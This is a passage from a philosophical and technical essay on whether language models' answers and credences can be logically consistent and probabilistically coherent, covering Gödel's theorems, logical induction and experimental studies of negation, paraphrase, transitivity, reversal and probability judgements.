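The second policy answers an exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, which asks for an arithmetical theory that is complete, consistent and axiomatisable. The single axiom "everything is equal to everything else" is enough, but it is absurd as a theory of numbers. Any model worth using must therefore either abstain or contradict itself.

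A consistent model that accepts Q must leave infinitely many arithmetical sentences unsettled. Suppose it left only finitely many unsettled, say ten and their negations. We could add one sentence from each pair in some consistent way to get a complete, consistent set. That set would still be decidable, because it would differ from the original by only ten sentences. But no complete, consistent and decidable set of arithmetical sentences contains Q.

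The contradictions in the third policy may also be hard to find. The model never accepts both a sentence and its negation, so asking it about both would not reveal a contradiction. Some finite group of its answers implies a contradiction, as the five answers about the platypus did, but the theorem sets no limit on the size of the group or the length of the derivation.

Gödel's theorems apply to the deductive closure of an assent set, not to the set itself. If the model is consistent and accepts Q, the closure is a theory with recognisable axioms, so it is incomplete, and the model can't accept any sentence that the closure leaves undecided. But the closure may contain many sentences that the model doesn't accept. A system "cannot prove" a sentence if no derivation of it exists, however long, whereas a model may fail to accept a sentence because its derivation has twelve steps.

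The same argument would apply to a human mathematician if a computer could in principle predict her answers to every arithmetical question. She would have the same options as the model, and would presumably abstain on some questions.

### Credences and logical induction

A similar argument shows that no coherent credence function whose values a computer can calculate gives Q a credence above zero. Bayesians therefore cannot avoid the dilemma by giving an open question a credence of 0.5 instead of abstaining.

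Suppose that one did, and that a procedure could calculate its values as accurately as we liked. We could then use it to build a set of sentences:

1. Start with the axioms of Q, which together have a credence above zero.
2. Take the next sentence s from a list of all arithmetical sentences. The credence in everything chosen so far divides into two parts, the credence in all of it together with s and the credence in all of it together with "not s". At least one part is above zero.
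3. Calculate both parts more and more accurately until one of them is clearly above zero, and add s or "not s" accordingly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the rest of the list.

For example, suppose Q has a credence of 0.6, made up of 0.35 for Q together with the first sentence and 0.25 for Q together with that sentence's negation. We can then add either the sentence or its negation. The resulting set is complete, because we add one member of every pair. It is consistent, because every finite part of it has a credence above zero and a coherent believer gives contradictions a credence of zero. It is decidable, because we can check any sentence by running the procedure until it reaches that sentence. But no complete, consistent and decidable set contains Q, so there is no such credence function.

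A standard network is incoherent for a simpler reason. It gives every token a nonzero probability, so the Minimal Assent Connection assigns even an obvious contradiction a nonzero credence. The argument above shows that no program can make the network's credences fully coherent by correcting them afterwards, unless it gives Q a credence of zero.

Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) respond in *Logical Induction* by requiring coherence only in the limit. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to sentences day by day, while a separate process gradually proves theorems. As in the Dutch book argument, they treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. The algorithm must set its prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices of s and "not s" stayed well above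 a dollar in total, a trader could make such profits by selling both tickets every day, so their sum must eventually settle at a dollar.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can meet this standard. Its probabilities converge to limits that are coherent and equal 1 for every sentence that the other process proves. This is compatible with the impossibility result because the limits are not computable, and the computable probabilities on any given day may be incoherent. The algorithm can also learn to give high probabilities to a whole class of theorems before the other process proves them. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the algorithm learns to give each possible value of a distant digit a probability of about 10 per cent until the digit has been calculated.

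The algorithm is far too slow to use, and the theorem doesn't establish how long any particular incoherence will last. The theorem still gives a more reasonable standard than full coherence for a reasoner with limited time. By this standard, a model's credences can contain errors, as long as the errors don't follow patterns that someone could easily exploit.

### Finite windows and unlimited memory

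Real models have finite context windows. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100,000, or 10^500,000, prompts that fill the window exactly. Because this number is finite, every question about how the model responds to these prompts is decidable in principle. For example, we could find out whether any of them makes the model output a certain word, when it always picks the most probable token, by trying them all. In practice there are far too many to try. If every atom in the observable universe were a computer that had tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested fewer than 10^107 prompts.

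The results about idealised models mostly don't carry over to real ones. A finite assent set is never deductively closed, but that is because every deductive closure is infinite, which doesn't depend on Gödel's theorems. No theorem stops a real model from being consistent and complete for the arithmetical questions that fit into its window. A finite list of the true answers exists, and a model could in principle match it. Such a list would settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because the conjecture takes only a few lines to state. Nobody knows how to find the list, and no single program could produce the right list for every size of window, since such a program would decide all arithmetical truth. So the theorems limit any general method for building ever larger models that are perfect at arithmetic, but they don't identify a question that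 a given model must get wrong.

Many systems now let a model read and change files or databases. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that a language model with fixed weights can be Turing-complete if it has unlimited external memory.

Turing's argument about halting then applies. Suppose a program could always tell, from a description of such a system and the initial contents of its memory, whether the system would ever output "done". We could then set up a system that runs this program on a description of itself, outputs "done" if the program answers "never", and otherwise never outputs "done". The program would be wrong about that system, so no program can answer every question of this kind. The question becomes decidable if we set a limit, such as a million steps, because we can run the system for that many steps and look.

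With unlimited time, a system can also accept a deductively closed set of sentences, by searching for a derivation of each sentence from Q and accepting the sentence if it finds one. But it sometimes searches forever, and an observer can't always tell whether it will eventually answer. The system still can't be both consistent and complete, because we could then decide its assent set by waiting for it to accept each sentence or its negation.

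### Claims that the theorems limit language models

Several papers apply the theorems directly to language models, usually without checking that the models meet the theorems' conditions. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) survey research on hallucinations, which are plausible but false or unfaithful answers. They call language models "complex formal systems" and infer from the second incompleteness theorem that the models cannot verify their own consistency. They conclude from this and two other considerations that logical inconsistencies are unavoidable.

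The conclusion doesn't follow, because a system that can't prove its own consistency can still be consistent. Peano arithmetic is such a system, and hardly any mathematician expects to find a contradiction in it. The theorem also applies only to consistent systems, but the survey uses it to explain why models contradict themselves. If a model's assent set is inconsistent, its closure contains every sentence, including the one that expresses the set's consistency.

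If an idealised model is consistent and accepts enough arithmetic, it cannot accept the arithmetical sentence expressing that the set of sentences it assents to is consistent. But that is a single, very long sentence about numbers, and the model's inability to accept it has little to do with whether a chatbot can spot a contradiction in its own essay.

Li and colleagues also define consistency at one point as the property that every response is an acceptable answer to its query. That is a kind of accuracy, and a model could lack it without contradicting itself. They use Gödel's first theorem to explain factual errors, such as a model giving the wrong year for Joe Biden's inauguration. The theorem doesn't explain this error, because the date isn't undecidable in any relevant system and a model can get it right with better data. They also remark that a model writes one token at a time, without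 first seeing the whole text. This is a more promising explanation of contradictions, but it doesn't depend on Gödel's theorems.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses Gregory Chaitin's version of the first theorem to argue that any set of safeguards will let some harmful prompts through. Chaitin's version concerns the length of computer programs. There are only finitely many programs of at most n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt, so if there are infinitely many harmful prompts, some cannot be output by any program that short. Suppose a checker could verify this for a particular prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs and output the first prompt the checker verified. This program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number for everything else, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. Yet it outputs a prompt that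 supposedly no program that short can output, so the checker can never verify such a claim when n is large.

This shows that the checker can't verify certain truths about how long programs have to be. It doesn't follow that the checker will let a harmful prompt through, because a filter that blocked every prompt, though useless, would block all the harmful ones without verifying anything about programs. Safeguards may well be impossible to perfect for other reasons, such as the variety of ways to word a request, and Vassilev describes several attacks that exploit that variety.

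Vassilev extends the result to real models with finite windows, but the argument is even weaker there. The search program has to include the checker's own code. If the checker is a neural network that takes up a gigabyte, the program is at least eight billion bits long. A prompt of 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only about 1.7 million bits, so a program much shorter than the search program can produce any prompt, and no contradiction arises. Vassilev's stronger point is that nobody could test all the prompts that fit into a window.

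*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, draft of September 2026) makes the most general claim, that every finite system of rules that is consistent and expressive enough has a theorem about its own blind spots that it can't produce by itself. Buono applies this to a language model by treating each possible context as a rule for adding the most probable next token, which makes the model an enormous but finite lookup table.

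In an appendix, Buono concedes that practical language models probably don't meet the condition on expressiveness, and that a model can contradict itself across prompts, so the theorem could apply only to a single run with a fixed context. That leaves very little for the theorem to cover, because a single run produces one finite text. Yet Buono later describes the result as a direct corollary for any model that produces text with finitely many parameters, which is hard to reconcile with those concessions. Buono also wrongly assumes that a procedure can decide which sentences a system derives because it can list all the derivations. Listing them can confirm that a sentence is derivable, but it can't generally show that a sentence isn't. For Q, which is among the weakest systems the theorem is supposed to cover, derivability is undecidable.

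Other papers try to prove that hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) reports that Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any disagreement between a computable model and a computable "ground truth" function, and show that no model can learn every such function. The proof uses the same diagonal method as Turing's. Given a list of models and a list of questions, we can define a ground truth function that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second, and so on. Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong.

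But the function depends on the list of models. The argument shows that for any such list there is some body of "facts" that every model on it would get partly wrong, not that every model must be wrong about our world's geography or history. Under this definition "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination unless it happens to be the answer the function gives, although a sensible reasoner avoids the problem by abstaining. Karpowicz also cites Suzuki and colleagues, who show that hallucinations can become statistically negligible if the training data are good and plentiful enough. Banerjee and colleagues argue from Gödel that a model can't verify its answers because its training data are incomplete. But missing facts are a different kind of incompleteness from Gödel's, in which a formal system can neither prove nor disprove some sentence of its language.

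A statistical result that Karpowicz attributes to Kalai and Vempala explains everyday errors better. They proved that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate at least equal to the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. These are ordinary facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, and developers can measure their share.

Karpowicz's own theorem states that when the parts of a model compete over a fact they share, no way of combining their information can have four desirable properties at once, including truthful reporting and adding no unsupported confidence. The proof uses the economics of auctions and the mathematics of probability, not Gödel's theorems, so the mismatch between models and formal systems doesn't affect it. Karpowicz offers a comparison with Gödel only as speculation for future work, and notes that the theorem doesn't show that any answer is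 false. In one worked example, a tiny model correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox" and still shows the unsupported confidence that the theorem describes.

Pavlovic and Pavlovic (2023), in *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot religions*, reach almost the opposite conclusion from the other authors. They point out that Gödel's theorem concerns a single fixed theory, whereas a learner can keep changing both its theory and how it interprets the theory. They compare this to a salesman who makes a false claim to close a deal, confident that he can come up with further claims to support it. They prove that when an outcome depends on which explanation is in use, some explanation correctly predicts the outcome of its own use. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. Pavlovic and Pavlovic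 argue that bots could therefore reach beliefs that are "complete in a suitable sense" and that no test would falsify.

Pavlovic and Pavlovic's result doesn't conflict with Gödel's first theorem, because "complete" in their sense doesn't mean settling every sentence of a language. A learner that keeps adding axioms is incomplete at every stage if it is consistent, accepts Q and has recognisable axioms. It may approach completeness in the limit, much as a logical inductor approaches coherence. The result is more useful as a warning that self-confirming beliefs can still be false.

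### Human minds and proof checkers

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. According to the argument, given any consistent machine that proves theorems, a mathematician can see that the machine's sentence G is true, although the machine can't prove it. If the argument worked, human mathematicians could do something that no language model could.

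Most logicians and philosophers reject the argument, for a reason Hilary Putnam gave early on. The mathematician can see only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a system with enough arithmetic can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, she would have to know that the system is consistent, and she has no general way of knowing this about a complicated machine or about herself. A language model also doesn't have to restrict itself to what one system can prove. It can accept the sentence G for Peano arithmetic on the basis of text showing that mathematicians trust Peano arithmetic, much as a student would. The closure of its assent set, if consistent, then leaves some other sentence undecided.

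Models increasingly write proofs for a program such as Lean or Coq to check. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of its own formal system, so an accepted theorem is just as secure even if the model constantly contradicts itself and proposes many bad proofs for every good one. The guarantee depends on whether the checker's system is sound, whether its programmers implemented it correctly, and whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means. If someone translates the problem badly, the checker will still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

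Gödel's theorems do apply to the checker's system. If it is consistent, some arithmetical sentences have neither a proof nor a disproof in it, and a model that is better at finding proofs cannot change that. Buono claims that when a model is combined with a checker, an undecidable sentence remains even if the model alone is too weak for the theorem to apply to it. This is true of suitable checkers, but it would be equally true if the proofs came from a person or from a program that generated text at random.

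## Whether models' answers are logically consistent

No theorem implies that a real language model must contradict itself on questions that fit into its context window, so only experiments can show whether models do. Researchers ask a model related questions and check whether its answers could all be true. Fluri and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this can reveal mistakes even when nobody knows the right answers. For example, if a chess program gives different values to a position and its equivalent mirror image, at least one of the values is wrong.

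Many published "consistency" scores also require correct answers, and some count a refusal to answer as an inconsistency, so these scores can make a model look more contradictory than it is.

### Negation and the contrapositive

In April 2026, Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave several models 350 groups of five questions, to which the possible answers were "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined". In one group, the first question states that it is raining and that if it is raining, the ground is wet. It then asks, "Is the ground wet?" The other four questions each change one thing:

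- The contrapositive version replaces the conditional with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining."
- The double negation asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.
- The single negation asks, "Is the ground not wet?", which reverses the right answer.
- The passive version asks, "Is the ground made wet?"

The last four columns of the table give the percentage of groups in which the model got both the first question and the changed version right.

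| Model | First question right | All five right | Contrapositive | Double negation | Single negation | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
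| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

In nearly 39 per cent of the groups, GPT-5.4-mini got the first question right and at least one of the others wrong. It got the contrapositive wrong far more often than the passive, so the logical change seems to matter more than the new wording.

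Reasoning before answering greatly improved GPT-5.4-mini but left GPT-5.4's overall score at 86.6 per cent. GPT-5.4's score on stacked negations rose from 50 to 94 per cent, while its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92 to 20. Excluding those questions, it scores 97.7 per cent with reasoning and 85.7 without. On the "all" and "some" questions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning wrongly answered "cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250. If this answer is a way of abstaining, the model does not contradict itself when it answers "yes" to an equivalent question, but it fails to accept something that follows from what it accepts. If the answer means that the premises leave the matter open, it conflicts with the "yes".

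Older models handled negation worse. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models were no better than smaller ones at detecting negation, and sometimes worse, and that only fine-tuning on instructions reduced the problem.

### Implication

Ward and colleagues found no clear trend in their test of implication, which uses groups of three sentences like those about blackbirds and wings. Larger Claude and Mistral models were somewhat more coherent, but Claude-instant-1.2 was the most coherent model they tested.

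Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, devised a stricter measure for pretrained models. They convert token probabilities into estimates of how likely each word is to be an acceptable continuation, then calculate the probability that a logical constraint holds. For example, a constraint might be that if "bird" is acceptable after "A blackbird is a kind of", then "animal" is too. If the estimates are 0.9 for "bird" and 0.6 for "animal", and we treat them as independent, the constraint fails with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and holds with probability 0.64.

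This sounds respectable, but "if P then Q" is true in three of the four rows of its truth table, so estimates of 0.5 for both words would give 0.75. Richardson and colleagues therefore rescale the result so that 0 is the level of chance and 1 is perfect:

(0.64 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75) = −0.44

The imaginary model does worse than chance. The real pretrained models also did poorly on tests of negation, mutual exclusion and consistency, and larger models satisfied some constraints less often than smaller models did.

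### Paraphrase

A model should give the same answer to "Is it true that cats are mammals?" and "Based on established facts, is the statement 'cats are mammals' accurate?" Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested harder questions about facts and mathematics. They had a model reword each question and discarded rewordings that were too close to the original or failed either of two automatic checks that the meaning was the same. People who compared about 1,250 of the question pairs agreed with the checks in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. Faghih and colleagues then put all the versions to 13 models, the newest from 2025, with random sampling of the models' output turned off.

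Rewording usually changed average accuracy by five points or less, but individual answers were much less stable. In the worst cases, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across wordings for 23 per cent of questions, and 47 per cent of the sets of wordings contained conflicting verdicts. The second figure only approximates a rate of contradiction because graders marked answers to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two different wrong answers therefore counted as agreement, while a wrong answer and a refusal counted as a conflict.

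Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found no significant effect of phrasing on overall performance in 104 comparisons. The two findings are compatible, because overall performance stays the same if a new wording makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right.

### Transitivity

If a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C and C worse than A, its three answers can't all be true, because "worse than" is transitive. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three military targets. Attacking the first would make civilians watch soldiers die, attacking the second would destroy an ally's tanks, and attacking the third would destroy a religious site.

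In the experiment, five models read pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and chose the worse one. Each description violated one of seven moral principles, so a full set had 21 pairs. Each model answered 12 sets, covering six levels of severity with the descriptions in both orders. The models did not reason before answering, and Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each choice from the next-token distribution.

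In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the seven principles fitted every choice to which the model gave the higher probability. That is far more than chance would produce, although Wasson and colleagues emphasise the failures. There are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways to answer 21 such questions, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking, so random answers would fit one in about one set in 416.

However, swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases, and almost reversed the ranking in one of Grok's sets. The rankings may partly reflect the order in which the descriptions appeared. A model that always chose the first description would produce a perfect ranking if the pairs happened to be arranged suitably, and swapping the descriptions would reverse it. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models seemed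 to have a stable moral ranking, but averaging had created much of this stability.

Models that grade other texts also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5 when they judge long answers to questions.

### Reversal

Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse" in 2023. A model may name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but be unable to say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. People often summarise this as learning "A is B" without learning "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this summary can mislead, because "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". For example, "A bird is a blackbird" doesn't follow from "A blackbird is a bird".

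A model that answers "I don't know" to the reversed question hasn't contradicted itself, but its answers aren't deductively closed, even for a surprisingly simple inference.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact was that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. For this fact, the direct question was where Oasis first played, and the reverse question was which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The results for GPT-5 count only facts it could supply when given the original passage up to where the fact appeared. Without reasoning, it correctly answered 82.9 per cent of the direct questions and 74 per cent of the reverse ones. Reasoning reduced the gap from nine points to two.

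In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the connection but can't always recall it when asked in reverse. If that is right, a model's assent set may contain both directions of a fact that the model can state in only one, because the model only has to say "yes" to a complete sentence.

### Confident answers that stand alone

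A model can give the right answer to a question every time and still be easily misled into a wrong one. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) tested a Qwen3 model on 995 questions it had answered correctly in all 30 trials. One question was who the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union was in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). When the prompt included misleading material, such as other agents agreeing on the wrong answer, Jacob Palis, accuracy over the 995 questions fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent.

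Xu and colleagues thought that the answers most likely to collapse would be those with little related knowledge around them. They collected 2,000 facts, each with about eight neighbouring facts, and defined a score:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are how often it answers each of the m neighbouring questions correctly. If a model is always right about the main fact but gets four neighbours right 100%, 90%, 90% and 20% of the time, the score is about 0.63. The score is zero if the model always gets any one neighbour wrong.

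Among answers that had been perfectly stable, those with high scores were more likely to stay correct under pressure. When other agents gave misleading information, the Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 100 to 82.4 per cent on the highest-scoring 35 per cent of facts, and from 99.4 to 70.8 per cent on the lowest-scoring 35 per cent. The other three models showed similar differences, and the gap did not clearly narrow in larger models in the Qwen2.5 series.

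The score measures whether the neighbouring answers are correct, so a model whose answers about Brazilian mathematics were consistent but false would score low. Giving way to contradiction also isn't always a fault, since someone who knows one isolated fact about a mathematician has some reason to doubt her memory when several people confidently say otherwise. The result is still useful because it shows that repeated sampling can miss a large difference in how firmly a model holds two answers.

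### Capability, reasoning and enforcement

More capable models tend to be more consistent, but there are many exceptions. For example, o4-mini did better on Gu and Chen's test than GPT-5.4, a newer model. Reasoning helps most when a question needs working out, as with stacked negations, or when a fact is hard to recall. It helps less reliably when the prompt is misleading. When other agents misled Qwen2.5 about low-scoring facts, asking it to think step by step lowered its accuracy from 74.0 to 68.1 per cent, but asking it to reconsider its first answer raised its accuracy to 76.7 per cent. None of these experiments includes the strongest models now available.

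Researchers have also tried to enforce consistency from outside the model. In 2021, Kassner and colleagues built BeliefBank, which stores a model's answers together with a list of logical constraints. A constraint solver chooses which answers to change by minimizing a total penalty, and changing a confident answer adds a larger penalty. Given the five answers about the platypus, it would probably change the one about live young. The system also includes relevant stored answers in later prompts. Kassner and colleagues found that BeliefBank made the answers more consistent and more accurate. But the constraints had to be supplied separately and the model itself didn't change, so the consistency was a property of the whole system.

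A second approach changes the weights. Training can penalise a model by the negative logarithm of the probability that a constraint holds, which is about 0.45 for the imaginary model's 0.64. The model can reduce this penalty either by becoming more confident that "animal" is acceptable or by becoming less confident about "bird". Consistency alone doesn't favour the first solution, so the method also needs to train the model on true statements.

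Deductive closure training (Akyürek et al., 2024) has a model write out consequences and contradictions of some initial statements, picks the most probable consistent combination of statements, and trains the model on it. Akyürek and colleagues reported that this made the model's answers more accurate. If the initial statements are false, however, the procedure can spread the error to their consequences.

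Training can also improve models' answers to reversed questions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data of a model with a billion parameters and raised its success on these questions from nearly zero to 50 per cent. Xu and colleagues taught a model 100 new facts while training it to give the same answers whatever text surrounded the question. Its accuracy under pressure was 60.6 per cent, compared with 33.4 per cent for the better of two ordinary methods. This training also makes answers harder to change, and Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use it to protect false beliefs from correction.

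These methods reduce particular kinds of inconsistency, but nobody has shown that they make a model's answers consistent in general.

### What a contradiction shows

Suppose a model gives the Boardwalk as the place Oasis first played in one conversation, and somewhere else in another. One explanation is that it has no belief about this. An interpretationist would say so if the model's answers varied too much for any ascribed belief to help predict them. That explanation may fit Grok's moral rankings, which changed drastically with the order of the descriptions. But it is a poor explanation for models in general, since even the least consistent model in Gu and Chen's test got 98.9 per cent of the first questions right.

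People also accept contradictions, and we still regard them as having beliefs. *Individual differences in thinking style and dealing with contradiction* describes an experiment in which 624 people rated how far they believed each of two contradictory descriptions. More than a third (234) leaned towards believing both, 187 believed one and disbelieved the other, and the remaining 203 gave other answers. Hardly anyone would conclude that the 234 believed neither description. The comparison with language models is loose, because the models were not tested on these descriptions. Wasson and colleagues, however, cite evidence that human choices, including moral ones, are transitive once researchers allow for some random variation.

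The model might instead have two inconsistent beliefs. This is the natural description if it reliably gives both answers, in several wordings, and draws further conclusions from each. A single pair of contradictory answers is weak evidence of inconsistent beliefs, because one of them may be an unlikely answer that was sampled by chance.

If each answer is reliable in its own kind of context, the model's beliefs look fragmented. But "fragment" may just be a name for whatever the model said in that context. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) partly answers this objection. It reports that random noise around a single ranking can't explain the inconsistencies in models' preferences, and that several underlying rankings predict the preferences better. However, Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of their 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings exactly,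 so fragments don't explain all the inconsistencies.

Finally, the two prompts may have been different questions. In English, "yes" in reply to "Is the ground not wet?" can mean that it is wet or that it isn't. People also reinterpret questions. *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?* reports interviews with people who had endorsed incompatible claims that HIV was created in different places. Some explained that they cared only about what the claims had in common, that someone had created HIV deliberately, and regarded the place as a detail. Their real opinions therefore didn't conflict.

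Researchers can partly separate these explanations. Repeating the question shows how much of the inconsistency is due to chance, and spelling it out more fully removes ambiguity. They can also show the model both of its answers and ask which is right. A model with fragmented beliefs should often be able to resolve the conflict, much as Lewis could once he noticed that his three beliefs about Princeton were inconsistent. If the model has no belief about the question, its choice should vary with details like the order of the answers.

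### Inconsistent text and the aim of truth

Even a genuine contradiction may not show that a model is irrational. Hofweber and colleagues raise this difficulty for models that have two standards to meet, truth and matching their training text. Suppose schoolbooks give one date for a battle and local histories give another. A model that gives the first date when the prompt resembles a schoolbook, and the second when it resembles a local history, is wrong at least once, but it has matched its training text well.

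This excuse explains only some of the failures in the experiments. It is plausible for disputed dates and moral judgements, which people write conflicting things about. It is much less plausible for the wet ground, since few people write both that rain makes the ground wet and that the ground stays dry in the rain. GPT-5.4-mini's trouble with contrapositives looks like a failure to work out what a statement implies. One could reply that people also make mistakes with complicated negations, and that a model of human text should reproduce them, but fine-tuning is supposed to remove such mistakes.

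The two standards also probably don't have equal authority after fine-tuning. Developers who reward truthful answers want the model to depart from its training text where the text is false. Hofweber and colleagues themselves hold that a model with this training ought to be consistent. On that view, the model shouldn't contradict itself, even if inconsistent training text explains why it does.

It is still uncertain how far fine-tuning has given a model the second standard. Comparing models before and after fine-tuning could provide evidence, but the results so far are mixed. Fine-tuning on instructions made models more sensitive to negation in Truong and colleagues' tests, but it made no difference to the coherence of the Mistral models in Ward and colleagues' test of implication.

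## Whether models' degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability

A model can answer yes-or-no questions consistently and still have incoherent credences. It might answer "yes" to p and "no" to not-p, yet assign 80 per cent to p and 40 per cent to not-p, when the two should sum to 100. Researchers test credences for coherence, proper updating and calibration, and a model can pass one of these tests while failing the others.

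### Coherence, updating and calibration

A test of coherence compares credences that a model has at the same time, while a test of updating compares its credences before and after it receives evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after the evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is on the first hypothesis than on the second. If rain and dry weather are equally likely, and dark clouds are four times as common before rain as before dry weather, then someone who sees dark clouds should put the odds of rain at 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8.

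Calibration is how closely credences match the facts. Someone is calibrated if about 70 per cent of the claims to which they give a credence of 0.7 are true, and likewise for every other credence. To measure this, researchers group claims by credence and find the gap between the average credence in each group and the share of its claims that are true. If a model gives 100 claims a credence of 0.9 and 80 are true, and gives another 100 a credence of 0.6 and 60 are true, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, or 0.05 on average.

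A calibrated forecaster can be incoherent. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days. A forecaster always answers "Will it rain tomorrow?" with the long-run average, 0.3. When people ask "Will tomorrow be wet?", she looks at the sky and says 0.9 on a quarter of days and 0.1 on the rest, and it rains at about those rates. All her forecasts are calibrated, but every day she has two different credences in the same proposition.

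A coherent person can also be badly calibrated. Someone who learned geography from a faulty atlas might have a credence of 0.9 that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 0.1 that it isn't, and be equally wrong about most other countries.

### Separate chats and a single chat

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested models with identities that hold for every coherent believer. For any two events A and B, for example,

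P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

The probabilities of two events must add up to the probability that both happen plus the probability that at least one happens. A model that gave the two events probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and gave 0.3 for both and 0.7 for at least one, would break this rule by 0.1. In tests, large language models' judgements often broke the rules of probability, in systematic ways that resembled human errors. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) cites studies by Fluri and colleagues (2023) and Paleka and colleagues (2025) in which larger models broke logical and probabilistic rules less often than smaller ones.

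In October 2026, Filbry, Melo and Gal, in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, reported a test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B on questions about future events. They used ten scenarios for each of three rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, a stronger claim can't be more probable than a weaker one that it implies, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Gemini broke all three when each question came in a separate chat:

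| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the US presidency in 2028? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | 55% |
| When October 2026 ends, will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass? | 60% | Will it hold 75% or more? | 80% |
| Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll from it reach four figures? | 10% |

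When related questions were asked in separate chats, nearly every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When they were asked one after another in the same chat, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10 per cent, Gemma failed in one scenario out of 30, and Qwen also improved markedly.

The figures for separate chats probably make the models look worse than they are. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a failure, so a model that said 50 per cent in one chat and 51 per cent for the opposite in another would fail. They also sampled the answers at random, which adds variation. Some of the paired descriptions weren't quite equivalent either. In one pair, one question was whether courts would "block" restrictions on postal ballots and the other was whether they would "strike down" the restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Even so,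 rounding and random variation are unlikely to explain why Gemini gave a Chinese blockade of Taiwan 35 per cent and no blockade 88 per cent.

Success within a single chat is also ambiguous. If a model's first answer was 50 per cent and is still in the chat, the model only has to subtract it from 100 to answer the second question. This requires applying the rule but not having a settled opinion about the election, and in a new chat the model might answer 40 and 60 instead. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply elementary rules of probability but lack a persistent representation shared across chats. If that is right, the credences given by the Minimal Assent Connection, which takes each one from a separate question, will tend to be incoherent even for models that reason well about probability.

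### Working out the right update

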